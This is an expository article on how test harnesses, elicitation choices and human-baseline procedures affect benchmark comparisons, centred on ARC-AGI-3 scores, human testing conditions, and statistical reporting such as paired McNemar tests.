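| The file, with text search | 27.2% |
| The file, with text search and Python | 38.3% |
| The file and all tools | 41.2% |

Code and the record each gave about the same modest score on their own, and a far higher one together. The record is a file that can run to more than 300,000 lines, which is too much to read but easy for a program to search. Python alone added 11 points, while the ability to write and edit files, which a model needs to keep its own notes, added only three.

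A complete record also made the size of the model's working context less important. When Fox and colleagues reduced the amount of text GPT-5.5 could hold before compaction from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, its score with the file went from 41.2% to 44.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the file, its score fell. Compaction condenses the conversation and can delete details that matter later, but a model with the full file can look them up.

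The file helped more in some games than in others. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the file and 34.2% on average without it. Without being told to, the model wrote its own simulator of the game and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. The file helped little in games where the current grid already shows nearly everything.

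With Claude Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% in a single run and 97.4% when Fox and colleagues reran some games and kept the better result. Picking the best run raises scores more for weaker models. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% and scored 60.1% when only the best of five runs per game counted.

PRO-LONG looks more like a general setting than a game-specific one, because it also helped in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Over five consecutive attempts, GPT-5.6 reached an average best score of 24.5% with the file and 13.5% without it. PRO-LONG still differs from the Provider Adapter because it uses code, while the Provider Adapter gives the model no tools.

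ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG to see how it would use code. In the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving guards, and one for checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its own tests had neither code nor a scratch pad.

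### Two mismatched comparisons

The figure that spread after Astra's release was 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin, who writes for The Next Web, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and that her own outlet had printed them side by side. A month earlier, The Decoder had covered OpenAI's experiment under a headline in which Sol beat Claude Opus 5, with 38.3% against 30.2%. These are the conditions behind the four scores:

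| Score | Games | Harness | Effort | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, 99.9% | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | High | ARC Prize |
| Sol, 7.8% | Semi-private | Standard | Max | ARC Prize |
| Sol, 38.3% | Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | Max | OpenAI |
| Opus 5, 30.2% | Semi-private | Standard | High | ARC Prize |

In the Standard harness at maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Using these scores in the first comparison reduces the ratio between the two models from thirteen to eight.

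The second can't be corrected in this way, because Sol and Opus 5 were tested on different games, with different harnesses and effort settings. It is also unclear which set of games is easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the semi-private games as much harder than the public ones, while the current testing policy describes the public games as harder. Sol's results in ARC Prize's harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the older description. If Sol also does worse on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings, it would have scored below 38.3% on the games that Opus 5 played.

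In the Standard harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's supporters could object that this harness put Sol at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder, the main dispute is whether ARC Prize reached OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. Running both models in the Provider Adapter harness would have answered that question.

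### One interface or each company's own

ARC Prize originally held that official scores should involve no special harness. It wants to measure how a system handles tasks nobody prepared it for, as people do when they play a game for the first time in the testing centre. In its view, a truly general AI would not need outside help with each new kind of task. A single plain interface also treats all companies alike. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should succeed with this interface, which gives the model all the information it needs to win and leaves what to write down up to the model.

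OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. It trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them in a state that ChatGPT and Codex customers never encounter. OpenAI recommends comparing models under production settings. It has a commercial interest in this advice, which includes using its newer API, but the advice also makes sense for someone who wants to know how well the product works.

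The two positions address different questions, and ARC Prize now presents them that way. Its case for comparing companies through one interface is sound, but the Standard harness is not fully neutral. It deletes a model's hidden reasoning between moves, which hurts a model trained to keep its plans there more than one that usually writes them in its replies. Deleting the reasoning also doesn't make the test more like the one people take, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning, but ARC Prize can't read it, so outsiders can't check what helped the model.

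Since Astra's release, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score. Its testing policy requires a clear label on each, and code execution stays off unless ARC Prize declares otherwise. But its summary table still has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 without naming the harness. A reader who relies on the table will repeat the mismatch Constantin described.

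### Results from October to December 2026

By late autumn, several leading models were close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores for both harnesses from ARC Prize's announcement of 4 December. The figure for Fable 5.2 in the right-hand column comes from ARC Prize's summary table, which does not name the harness, though it is almost certainly the Provider Adapter:

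| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, but Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter scores are now too close to 100% to distinguish these models, while the Standard scores still differ by more than 30 points. Those Standard differences may partly reflect skill at taking notes.

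Smaller models remain far behind. In ARC Prize's summary table, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November, although Inkling solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Some of these models might do better with another harness, judging by the year's Kaggle competition, whose winning systems are open source and run offline. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a mid-year prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs also won the final ranking in December, with 72.56%.

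*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for nine hours on a single graphics card. The agent tested its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed, and ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

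## How people were tested, and what that does to the comparison

A human baseline depends on test conditions as much as a model's score does. If researchers test people and models differently, that difference alone can determine which group scores higher. In one study of grammar, people beat language models. When another researcher added a few example sentences to the prompt, a model beat the people.

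### Forty practice sentences for people, none for models

"The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has a clause about the man inside a sentence about the keys. A reader has to match "man" with "holds" and "keys" with "are", despite the other nouns in between. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on such sentences by checking which form of the verb each model assigned the higher probability. When the inner clause was short ("that the man holds"), the largest model made almost no mistakes. With the three extra words "near the cabinet", all four models fell below chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns around it were plural. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they tended to assign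 a higher probability to "hold" than to "holds".

People had scored above chance on such sentences in an earlier experiment, which *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes. The participants were 61 Italian psychology students, who each judged 540 sentences over two sessions. Their test differed from GPT-2's in almost every respect:

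| | Students | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Italian | English |
| Instructions | Explained what kinds of error to look for | None |
| Practice | 40 sentences at the start of each session | None |
| Feedback | "Good!" or "Too bad..." after every sentence | None |
| Presentation | One word every half second | The whole sentence up to the verb |
| Response | Report whether the sentence contains an error | Probabilities of the two verb forms |

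In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen gave the task to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, with several example sentences in the prompt before each test sentence. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of research on what such models know about grammar, Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Millière and Rathkopf add that it also did well on sentences nested more deeply than any that people had been tested on. Chinchilla was a stronger model than GPT-2, but that is probably not the only reason it did better, because GPT-3, also far larger than GPT-2, had failed to beat chance in the same condition without examples.

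The students seem to have learned during the test. Lampinen reanalysed their answers and found that they were near chance the first few times they saw the difficult sentences, even after the practice block. Chinchilla may likewise have learned the pattern from its examples, in which case its score no longer shows what it had learned from ordinary text. Both apparently need some experience with the task before they do well.

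Chinchilla's lead over the students doesn't show that it handles grammar better than people. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and could not look back, while a language model can draw on every earlier word of the sentence.

### BIG-Bench Hard: new prompts for models, old scores for people

In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2022) collected 23 tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. The tasks included sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. When prompted to reason in writing before answering, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 tasks and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17.

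The raters' scores stayed the same throughout because Suzgun and colleagues did not retest them, so we don't know how much the raters' average would have risen with worked examples or a bonus for correct answers. The rise from zero is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had picked tasks on which models were behind, so the count could only go up. But the earlier results alone suggested that people were better at all 23 tasks, and much of that apparent lead depended on how the models had to answer.

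### ARC-AGI-1: an average of 64%, and 99% for the group

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people on all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each person five random tasks. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the results depended on the number of attempts and on whose success counted:

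| Attempts allowed | Average person | Tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

About ten people tried each task, so the right-hand column resembles pass@k with ten different solvers. If only 30% of people can solve a task, there is still a 97% chance that at least one of ten will solve it. A figure near 99% therefore shows that nearly every task is solvable by someone, but a typical participant failed more than a third of the tasks.

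LeGris and colleagues compared these results with Greenblatt's GPT-4o solver, which got 38.5% with one attempt and 42.0% with two. The average person scored 9 points higher than the solver with one attempt and 18 points higher with two. If a task counts as solved when at least one person solved it within two attempts, people lead by 56 points.

A second attempt raised the average person's score by about 25% and the solver's by only 9%, which LeGris and colleagues take as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. But the conditions were unequal, because people learned that their first answer was wrong and could think again, while the solver chose its submissions by a vote among its programs and received no feedback on the first.

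Other conditions probably lowered the human average. Participants received $10, plus a $1 bonus if they solved one randomly chosen task. Of the 946 people given evaluation tasks, 242 left some unfinished. Counting the unfinished tasks as failures would lower the average to 55.9%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 68.9%. Participants also had to build each answer with a mouse, and about 27% of their wrong answers had the wrong height or width, compared with 8% of the solver's. LeGris and colleagues describe their average as "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at that rate of pay.

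*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, gives a far higher baseline. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. o3-preview scored 75.7%, well above LeGris and colleagues' average of 64% and well below these two people. The three results come from different sets of tasks, and the public evaluation tasks seem to be easier than the private ones, so the average person might have scored below 64% on the tasks o3-preview was given.

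### ARC-AGI-2: two solvers are enough

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested people itself. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that 407 people worked alone at computers in a conference room, after a tutorial on the interface. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A candidate task remained eligible only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two attempts. Between two and ten people tried each task in the final benchmark, and at least two solved it.

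The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 rests on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. On the final tasks, people completed 75% of attempts when the foundation averaged the results by task, and solved 66% of the individual test grids they tried.

The rule also lets through some tasks that most people would fail. Suppose that one person in five can solve a task and ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

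1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 ≈ 62%.

Nobody applies the same rule to models. If two out of ten models solved a task, the leaderboard would still show each model's own score.

Selecting the tasks probably raised the human average only a little. Across all the tasks they tried, including those the foundation later dropped, people solved 62% of the test grids, four percentage points lower than on the final tasks. The foundation also found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles. A few specialists are therefore less likely to account for the results, although everyone tested had volunteered for a session of puzzles.

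### ARC-AGI-3: how people can score both 100% and 48%

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) covers 458 members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. Each played a game only once, without instructions, and earned about $130 plus $5 for every game completed. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people finished all its levels. ARC Prize excluded or revised games that proved too difficult, and on this basis states that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3.

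People also score 100% in a second sense, because the baseline is a human median and a player who matches it on every level scores 100% by definition. Each level's baseline excludes people who never finished that level, so the median for late levels describes the players who were good enough to get that far.

OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI would benefit from a low human figure, since its own model had just scored 38.3%, but ARC Prize's data make the estimate plausible. People played the 25 public games 342 times and finished 145 of those plays (42%). All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did.

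The game ka59 shows what unfinished games do to the average. It has seven levels, and ten people played it. Because later levels count for more, the best possible results were:

| Levels completed | Players | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 54% |
| 1 | 2 | 4% |
| 0 | 3 | 0% |

Even if all ten had played every level they completed at the baseline pace or faster, they would have averaged only 44%.

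Extra actions lower the average further, because the scoring formula squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the player's. Someone who finishes every level with 1.5 times the baseline's actions scores (1/1.5)², or 44%, and someone who takes twice as many scores 25%. Players who use fewer actions than the baseline can't make up for this, because the formula also caps scores. The average among people who finish a game will therefore usually be below 100%, even though the baseline comes from the median finisher.

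The contrast between "100% human-solvable" and models' scores of less than 1% uses two different measures. The human figure counts games that somebody can finish, and the model figure is an average efficiency score. A forum user, momom2, calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. But the models tested at launch would also have been far behind the average tester's 48%. The choice of measure matters more for later models. OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games is 62 points below the 100% baseline but only about 10 below its estimate for the average tester.

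The ARC Prize Foundation says that people and models received identical information, including the same short prompt, but their conditions differed. Unlike a model in the Standard harness, people saw a picture and kept their train of thought between moves, but the foundation gave them no scratch pad.

The payments may also have affected the baseline. People earned $5 for completing a game, however many actions they used, so they had little financial reason to play efficiently. If they used more actions than they needed, the baseline is too lenient and models' scores are too high. The bonus may also have encouraged people to leave a difficult game for an easier one. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players could take about 20. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, as well as attempts of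 30 actions or fewer, and both exclusions raise the completion rate.

### Which way each difference pushes

Most of these differences are present in other comparisons on abstraction benchmarks too. The last column shows how each typically affects people's lead over models:

| Condition | People | Models | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Often an animated guide and a quiz | Often a short prompt | Grows |
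| Practice | A tutorial task or a practice block | Often no examples, though training may include similar puzzles | Grows, unless training helps more |
| Feedback | Often learn whether an answer was right | Often none | Grows |
| Input | Coloured grids | Rows of digits | Probably grows |
| Notes and code | Often neither | Written reasoning, sometimes Python | Shrinks |
| Attempts | Two or three on ARC | One or two submissions, sometimes after thousands of trial programs | Grows with extra human attempts, shrinks with trial programs |
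| Time | A session of fixed length, or low pay for a long one | As much as the budget allows | Shrinks |
| Pay and effort | People may get bored, tired or careless | No need for payment or rest | Shrinks |
| Who counts | Researchers may drop careless participants | Failed runs may count as wrong | Grows |
| Which tasks count | Only those that some people solved | No matching filter | Grows |
| Average or best | Anyone's success may count | Usually one system | Grows if the best person counts |

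We can quantify only a few of these effects. In LeGris and colleagues' study, allowing three attempts instead of one raised the average score by 16 points, and counting a task as solved if any participant solved it added another 35. On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues found that people score 73% if only the first guess counts and 91% if later guesses count too. The effects of pay, fatigue and input format are mostly unknown, because few studies vary them while keeping everything else the same.

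The choice between average and best human scores also affects what "human level" means. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of anthropofabulation, a bias in which researchers score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Comparing one model with the combined successes of ten people is open to this criticism. But a low average partly reflects people who stopped trying, so a model that beats it has not necessarily beaten what people can do when they try.

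### Matching the constraints

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should compare humans with machines as carefully as psychologists compare adults with infants or animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it for longer, which suggests that they expect things to fall and that they drop toys because their hands are clumsy.

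A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak would be.

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons fairer, with examples from image recognition:

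- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog, while people notice nothing. When researchers made the network look through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool it were ones that made the cat look like a dog to people too.
- **Give people machine limits.** Networks confidently label some patterns of visual noise as, say, a crossword puzzle. People would normally never use that word. When they had to choose from the network's own list of labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
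- **Adapt the task to each side.** People recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but the pieces had been chosen to suit people. With pieces chosen for the network, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

On ARC, the first method could mean not letting a model run code because people can't, and the second could mean giving people the puzzles as digits. Lampinen's study was similar to the first method, but it gave the model an advantage that people had instead of a limit that people faced.

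Identical conditions can be unfair to one side. Firestone accepts this and uses his third method to address it. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning offer water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because money doesn't reward a rat. Similarly, showing people a grid as rows of digits would keep them from seeing its shapes, while pictures would hold back a model such as o3, which failed mainly at reading them. Banning written reasoning for both sides puts the model at a greater disadvantage, because people can still think silently before they answer.

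*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* likewise advises researchers to design studies around the differences between people and algorithms. Algorithms, unlike people, can repeat a task many times without tiring. Drivers watching for pedestrians also can't set aside what else they know about how pedestrians behave, while a program trained to detect them has only the skills its training gave it.

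If researchers can adapt the test separately for humans and machines, they can keep adapting it until they get the answer they expected. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons. Firestone asks researchers who draw a strong conclusion from a difference either to test whether some constraint explains it or to argue that none does, but he does not ask every study to equalise everything.

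His example of a difference that passes is telling whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple visual relations. The networks easily learned whether one shape was inside another but stayed at or near chance on same or different, which people find trivial. Human limits could not explain the result, since people succeeded, and Kim and colleagues had ruled out differences in visual sharpness. Firestone therefore counts it as a real gap in what those networks could do.

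## How to elicit and report a comparable score

A tester who wants a comparable score should first decide what it is meant to show. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to settle this before they run anything and to state it in their report. On an abstraction benchmark, the claim is usually one of these:

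| Claim | Conditions that fit it |
|---|---|
| How the bare model performs | One plain prompt for every model, no tools, one attempt, and a stated rule about written reasoning |
| What the model can do with tools | The tools and budget that users would have |
| The best the model can do | The best known prompt and harness for each model, and a generous budget |
| How the model compares with people | Instructions, practice and attempts planned for both sides together |

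### Where the guidance disagrees

ARC Prize tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that nobody gains from extra information or context. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, instead tells evaluators in its elicitation guidelines to use the highest-performing version of the model and harness they have, with at least a chain of thought, a command line and some way of managing long tasks (METR, 2024). It also recommends further training, which changes the weights and so goes beyond elicitation as defined here.

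ARC Prize wants to rank companies' models without favouring any of them, while METR wants to know how dangerous a model could become once users or thieves have worked on it. For METR, underestimating a model is therefore the more serious error. The AI Security Institute adds that attackers differ in skill and computing power, so the best a model can do also depends on who is using it.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* accepts both a standard harness for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses ended with much the same conclusion. The International Network makes the most useful distinction, which is that scoring should always be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to bring out each model's best performance.

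### How large elicitation gains can be

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *C* scores 40% on its own and 50% with a new technique. If a model without the technique would need training computation *C′* to reach 50%, then

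compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the technique did as much for this benchmark as five times the training computation. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one language benchmark | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain of thought | Above 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
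| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times higher |

Most of the figures are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published cases in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. For example, the tool-using model, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gains are also narrow, since a technique worth a factor of 20 on arithmetic may do nothing on other tasks. The unit is hard to apply to ARC. When Greenblatt's solver took GPT-4o to 43%, no model came near that score on its own, so *C′* could not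 be estimated.

The AI Security Institute still describes the gain from elicitation as equivalent to five to twenty times the training computation, but newer studies mostly report percentage points. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only four to six. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder tasks Opus gained more from the structured harnesses than the two smaller Claude models did. Starace also cites an earlier result in which more careful elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, from 33% to 62.2%.

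A large gain in score does not necessarily mean that the model can solve new kinds of task. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve the harness around the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, then compared the small model with the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. On 100 legal tasks, the small model scored 16 points higher than the larger one with one attempt but four points lower with 64 attempts. The improved harness mainly made the small model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. With 64 attempts, the small model solved 53 tasks in the original harness, and it solved 49 of those and seven others in the improved one.

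A better harness can also let a model solve a task it could not solve before. On one question that required looking up articles, the second search under the old harness repeated the question, and the model never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. With the improved harness, it found the article 125 times. But on the hardest questions of this kind, none of the 40 harnesses that the agent produced in one run made the small model score higher than a larger one. Pass@1 over all tasks would hide both patterns, so a report should also give pass@k and a breakdown by difficulty where the budget allows.

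### Tuning on separate tasks, with comparable effort

Prompts and harnesses need some trial and error, and the tasks used for it should not count towards the final score. The International Network says that counting them is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests examining the model's behaviour by hand on two to five tasks, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final test.

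Those proportions suit large benchmarks. With 120 tasks, they would leave only 24 to 36 for the final test, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 8 to 10 points. The International Network notes that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage. ARC avoids the problem by separating public tasks from withheld ones, so a tester can tune on the public tasks and report the score on the withheld ones.

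Comparing the two scores shows whether the tuning has carried over. ARC Prize accepts a new high score from an outside team only if its public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. METR likewise treats a much higher score on the development tasks as a sign of overfitting. ARC Prize also watches whether the gap narrows over time, which could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked.

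Tuning the test harness more for some models than for others can create score differences that don't reflect the models' abilities. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its study of the length of tasks AI can complete, and did less tuning for the rest. METR presents the results as lower bounds, which is reasonable for each model separately but doesn't make the bounds equally tight.

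Giving every model the same harness does not necessarily make their scores comparable either. On *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark about finding software vulnerabilities, Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of the tasks in a neutral harness and 16.7% in its developer's own. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 0% to 13.3% with the same change. Kimi made more tool calls in the neutral harness, so the difference came from what the calls achieved. These results show that a shared harness may suit none of the models it compares, though two models are too few to show that developers' harnesses are generally better.

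A practical compromise is to give each model the same number of tuning tasks, prompts and hours of work, and to report those numbers. The AI Security Institute also has its researchers report the techniques that failed, which saves others from repeating them and shows how hard the researchers tried. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then looks for one.

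### Prompt wording and the range to report

Older models could be extremely sensitive to wording. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that small changes in formatting shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For newer reasoning models on simple tests, the effect is often small. Epoch AI found that four popular testing libraries used four different prompts for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and that their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When it varied the prompt and temperature for an open OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that range.

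Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a science quiz unrelated to the grid puzzles, Google's small model Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, when software compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The ranking of the open models also became far more stable. On maths problems, a carefully written program that recognised equivalent answers worked about as well as the judge.

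A program can mark ARC answers without a language model as judge, by accepting grids written with brackets, commas or spaces and then comparing the cells. On ConceptARC, accepting any format raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 12 points. But better marking does not remove all of the variation between prompts. Human annotators checked a sample of the answers for Hua and colleagues, and on 27% of the questions the model was right with some of the 12 prompt templates and wrong with others.

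Testing with a single prompt therefore shows little about how stable a score is. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends using the average over many prompts to judge robustness, and each model's best prompt to choose a model for a product. Reporting the lowest and highest scores as well lets readers see whether a ranking holds across prompts. If the main reported score comes from the best prompt, the tester should choose that prompt on the tuning tasks, because choosing the best of 12 prompts on the final tasks favors lucky results and will overstate how well the prompt works.

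The prompts in such a range should differ only in wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes useful variants with a paraphrase, a reordered instruction and three solved examples. But for reasoning questions, it also includes a prompt that tells the model to think step by step, while the others ask for only the letter of the answer. A range across all of these prompts mixes sensitivity to wording with the effect of a chain of thought, which should be a separate condition.

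### One change at a time, and more than one run

To measure a setting's effect, a tester has to keep everything else the same, including details that are easy to overlook. Starace meant to give all three harnesses the same tools, but the simplest one kept its original web browser while the other two used a search tool. Comparisons with the simplest harness therefore mix the effect of the harness with the effect of the web tool.

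Other changes happen outside the tester's control. Many companies run open models on their own servers, and Epoch AI found that scores depended on which company it used. Some returned empty or shortened answers, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In one case, the requested reasoning effort never reached the model, so it performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The interface can also affect scores. On a test of customer-service agents, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and a standard one. Running a few tasks first is worthwhile, to check that the results roughly match published ones.

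Even with identical settings, a second run can give a different score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a version of Claude Sonnet scored 73.3% in one run and 86.7% in an exact repeat, a difference of two tasks out of 15. The largest effect of changing the harness was four tasks, only twice the difference between those identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent such variation, because the provider's servers can also cause it.

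The International Network advises running each task several times, and Epoch AI says testers usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times. ARC Prize reports a single run instead of an average, which keeps costs down but makes differences of a few points on its leaderboard hard to interpret. Repeating a random subset of the tasks would be a cheaper way to estimate the noise.

### A paired comparison

When two settings face the same tasks, we can compare them task by task. Suppose a model attempts 120 tasks, the size of ARC-AGI-2's public set, first with the old setting and then with a new one:

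| | New setting right | New setting wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old setting right** | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| **Old setting wrong** | 15 | 39 | 54 |
| **Total** | 75 | 45 | 120 |

The new setting gains 15 tasks and loses 6, so accuracy rises from 55% to 62.5%. The 99 tasks with the same result both times say nothing about which setting is better. An exact McNemar test looks only at the other 21. If the settings were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test asks how often 21 tosses would come out at least as lopsided as 15 to 6, in either direction:

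*p* = 2 × [C(21, 0) + C(21, 1) + … + C(21, 6)] / 2^21 = 2 × 82,160 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.08.

A difference this large would appear about 8% of the time by chance alone, so this is weak evidence of a real improvement. A common approximation, which compares (15 − 6)² / (15 + 6) with a chi-squared distribution, gives a p-value of 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A tester should choose the test in advance, because this result is significant under only one of the two.

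The two percentages alone don't determine *p*. If the new setting had gained nine tasks and lost none, accuracy would have risen by the same amount, but *p* would be 0.004. A report should therefore give the gains and losses, or preferably the result for every task. Testing more tasks would also help. With 240 tasks and the same proportions, there would be 30 gains and 12 losses, and *p* would be about 0.008.

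A high *p*-value does not show that two settings are equivalent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law-school entrance exam, is a good example of how to test for equivalence separately. It gives eight models the same questions under three prompting conditions and applies Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. An equivalence test then checks whether any difference is smaller than two percentage points. NIST, the US standards institute, has used results from 22 language models to try out statistical models that can often quantify uncertainty more precisely when the same tasks are run repeatedly.

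### Reading the failures

A wrong answer can come from the model, the harness or the provider, and only the transcripts show which. METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | METR's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on any task | A refusal, a simple format error, or a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix it, even during the final test, or count the run as a success |
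| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then count what remains as failures |
| Trade-off: a fix would help here but might do harm elsewhere | The model does mental arithmetic when it could run code | Treat it as either of the above |

Under this scheme, METR would clearly call a failure spurious when a model stops listing Tower of Hanoi moves with plenty of tokens left. GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets is harder to classify. METR counts using mental logic where code would have worked as a trade-off, but difficulty with unavoidable mental logic as a real failure. Whether GPT-4 really failed therefore depends on whether the test allows code, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

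METR allows testers to repair runs during the final test, which can conflict with the International Network's rule that evaluators should not look at those tasks while tuning. The two are compatible if the repair is mechanical, such as restarting a crashed run, and every model gets it. Anything more would favour whichever model the tester examined most closely. METR also wants a third party to be able to check the transcripts of failed runs. It describes its scheme as informed guesswork that it has not tested experimentally.

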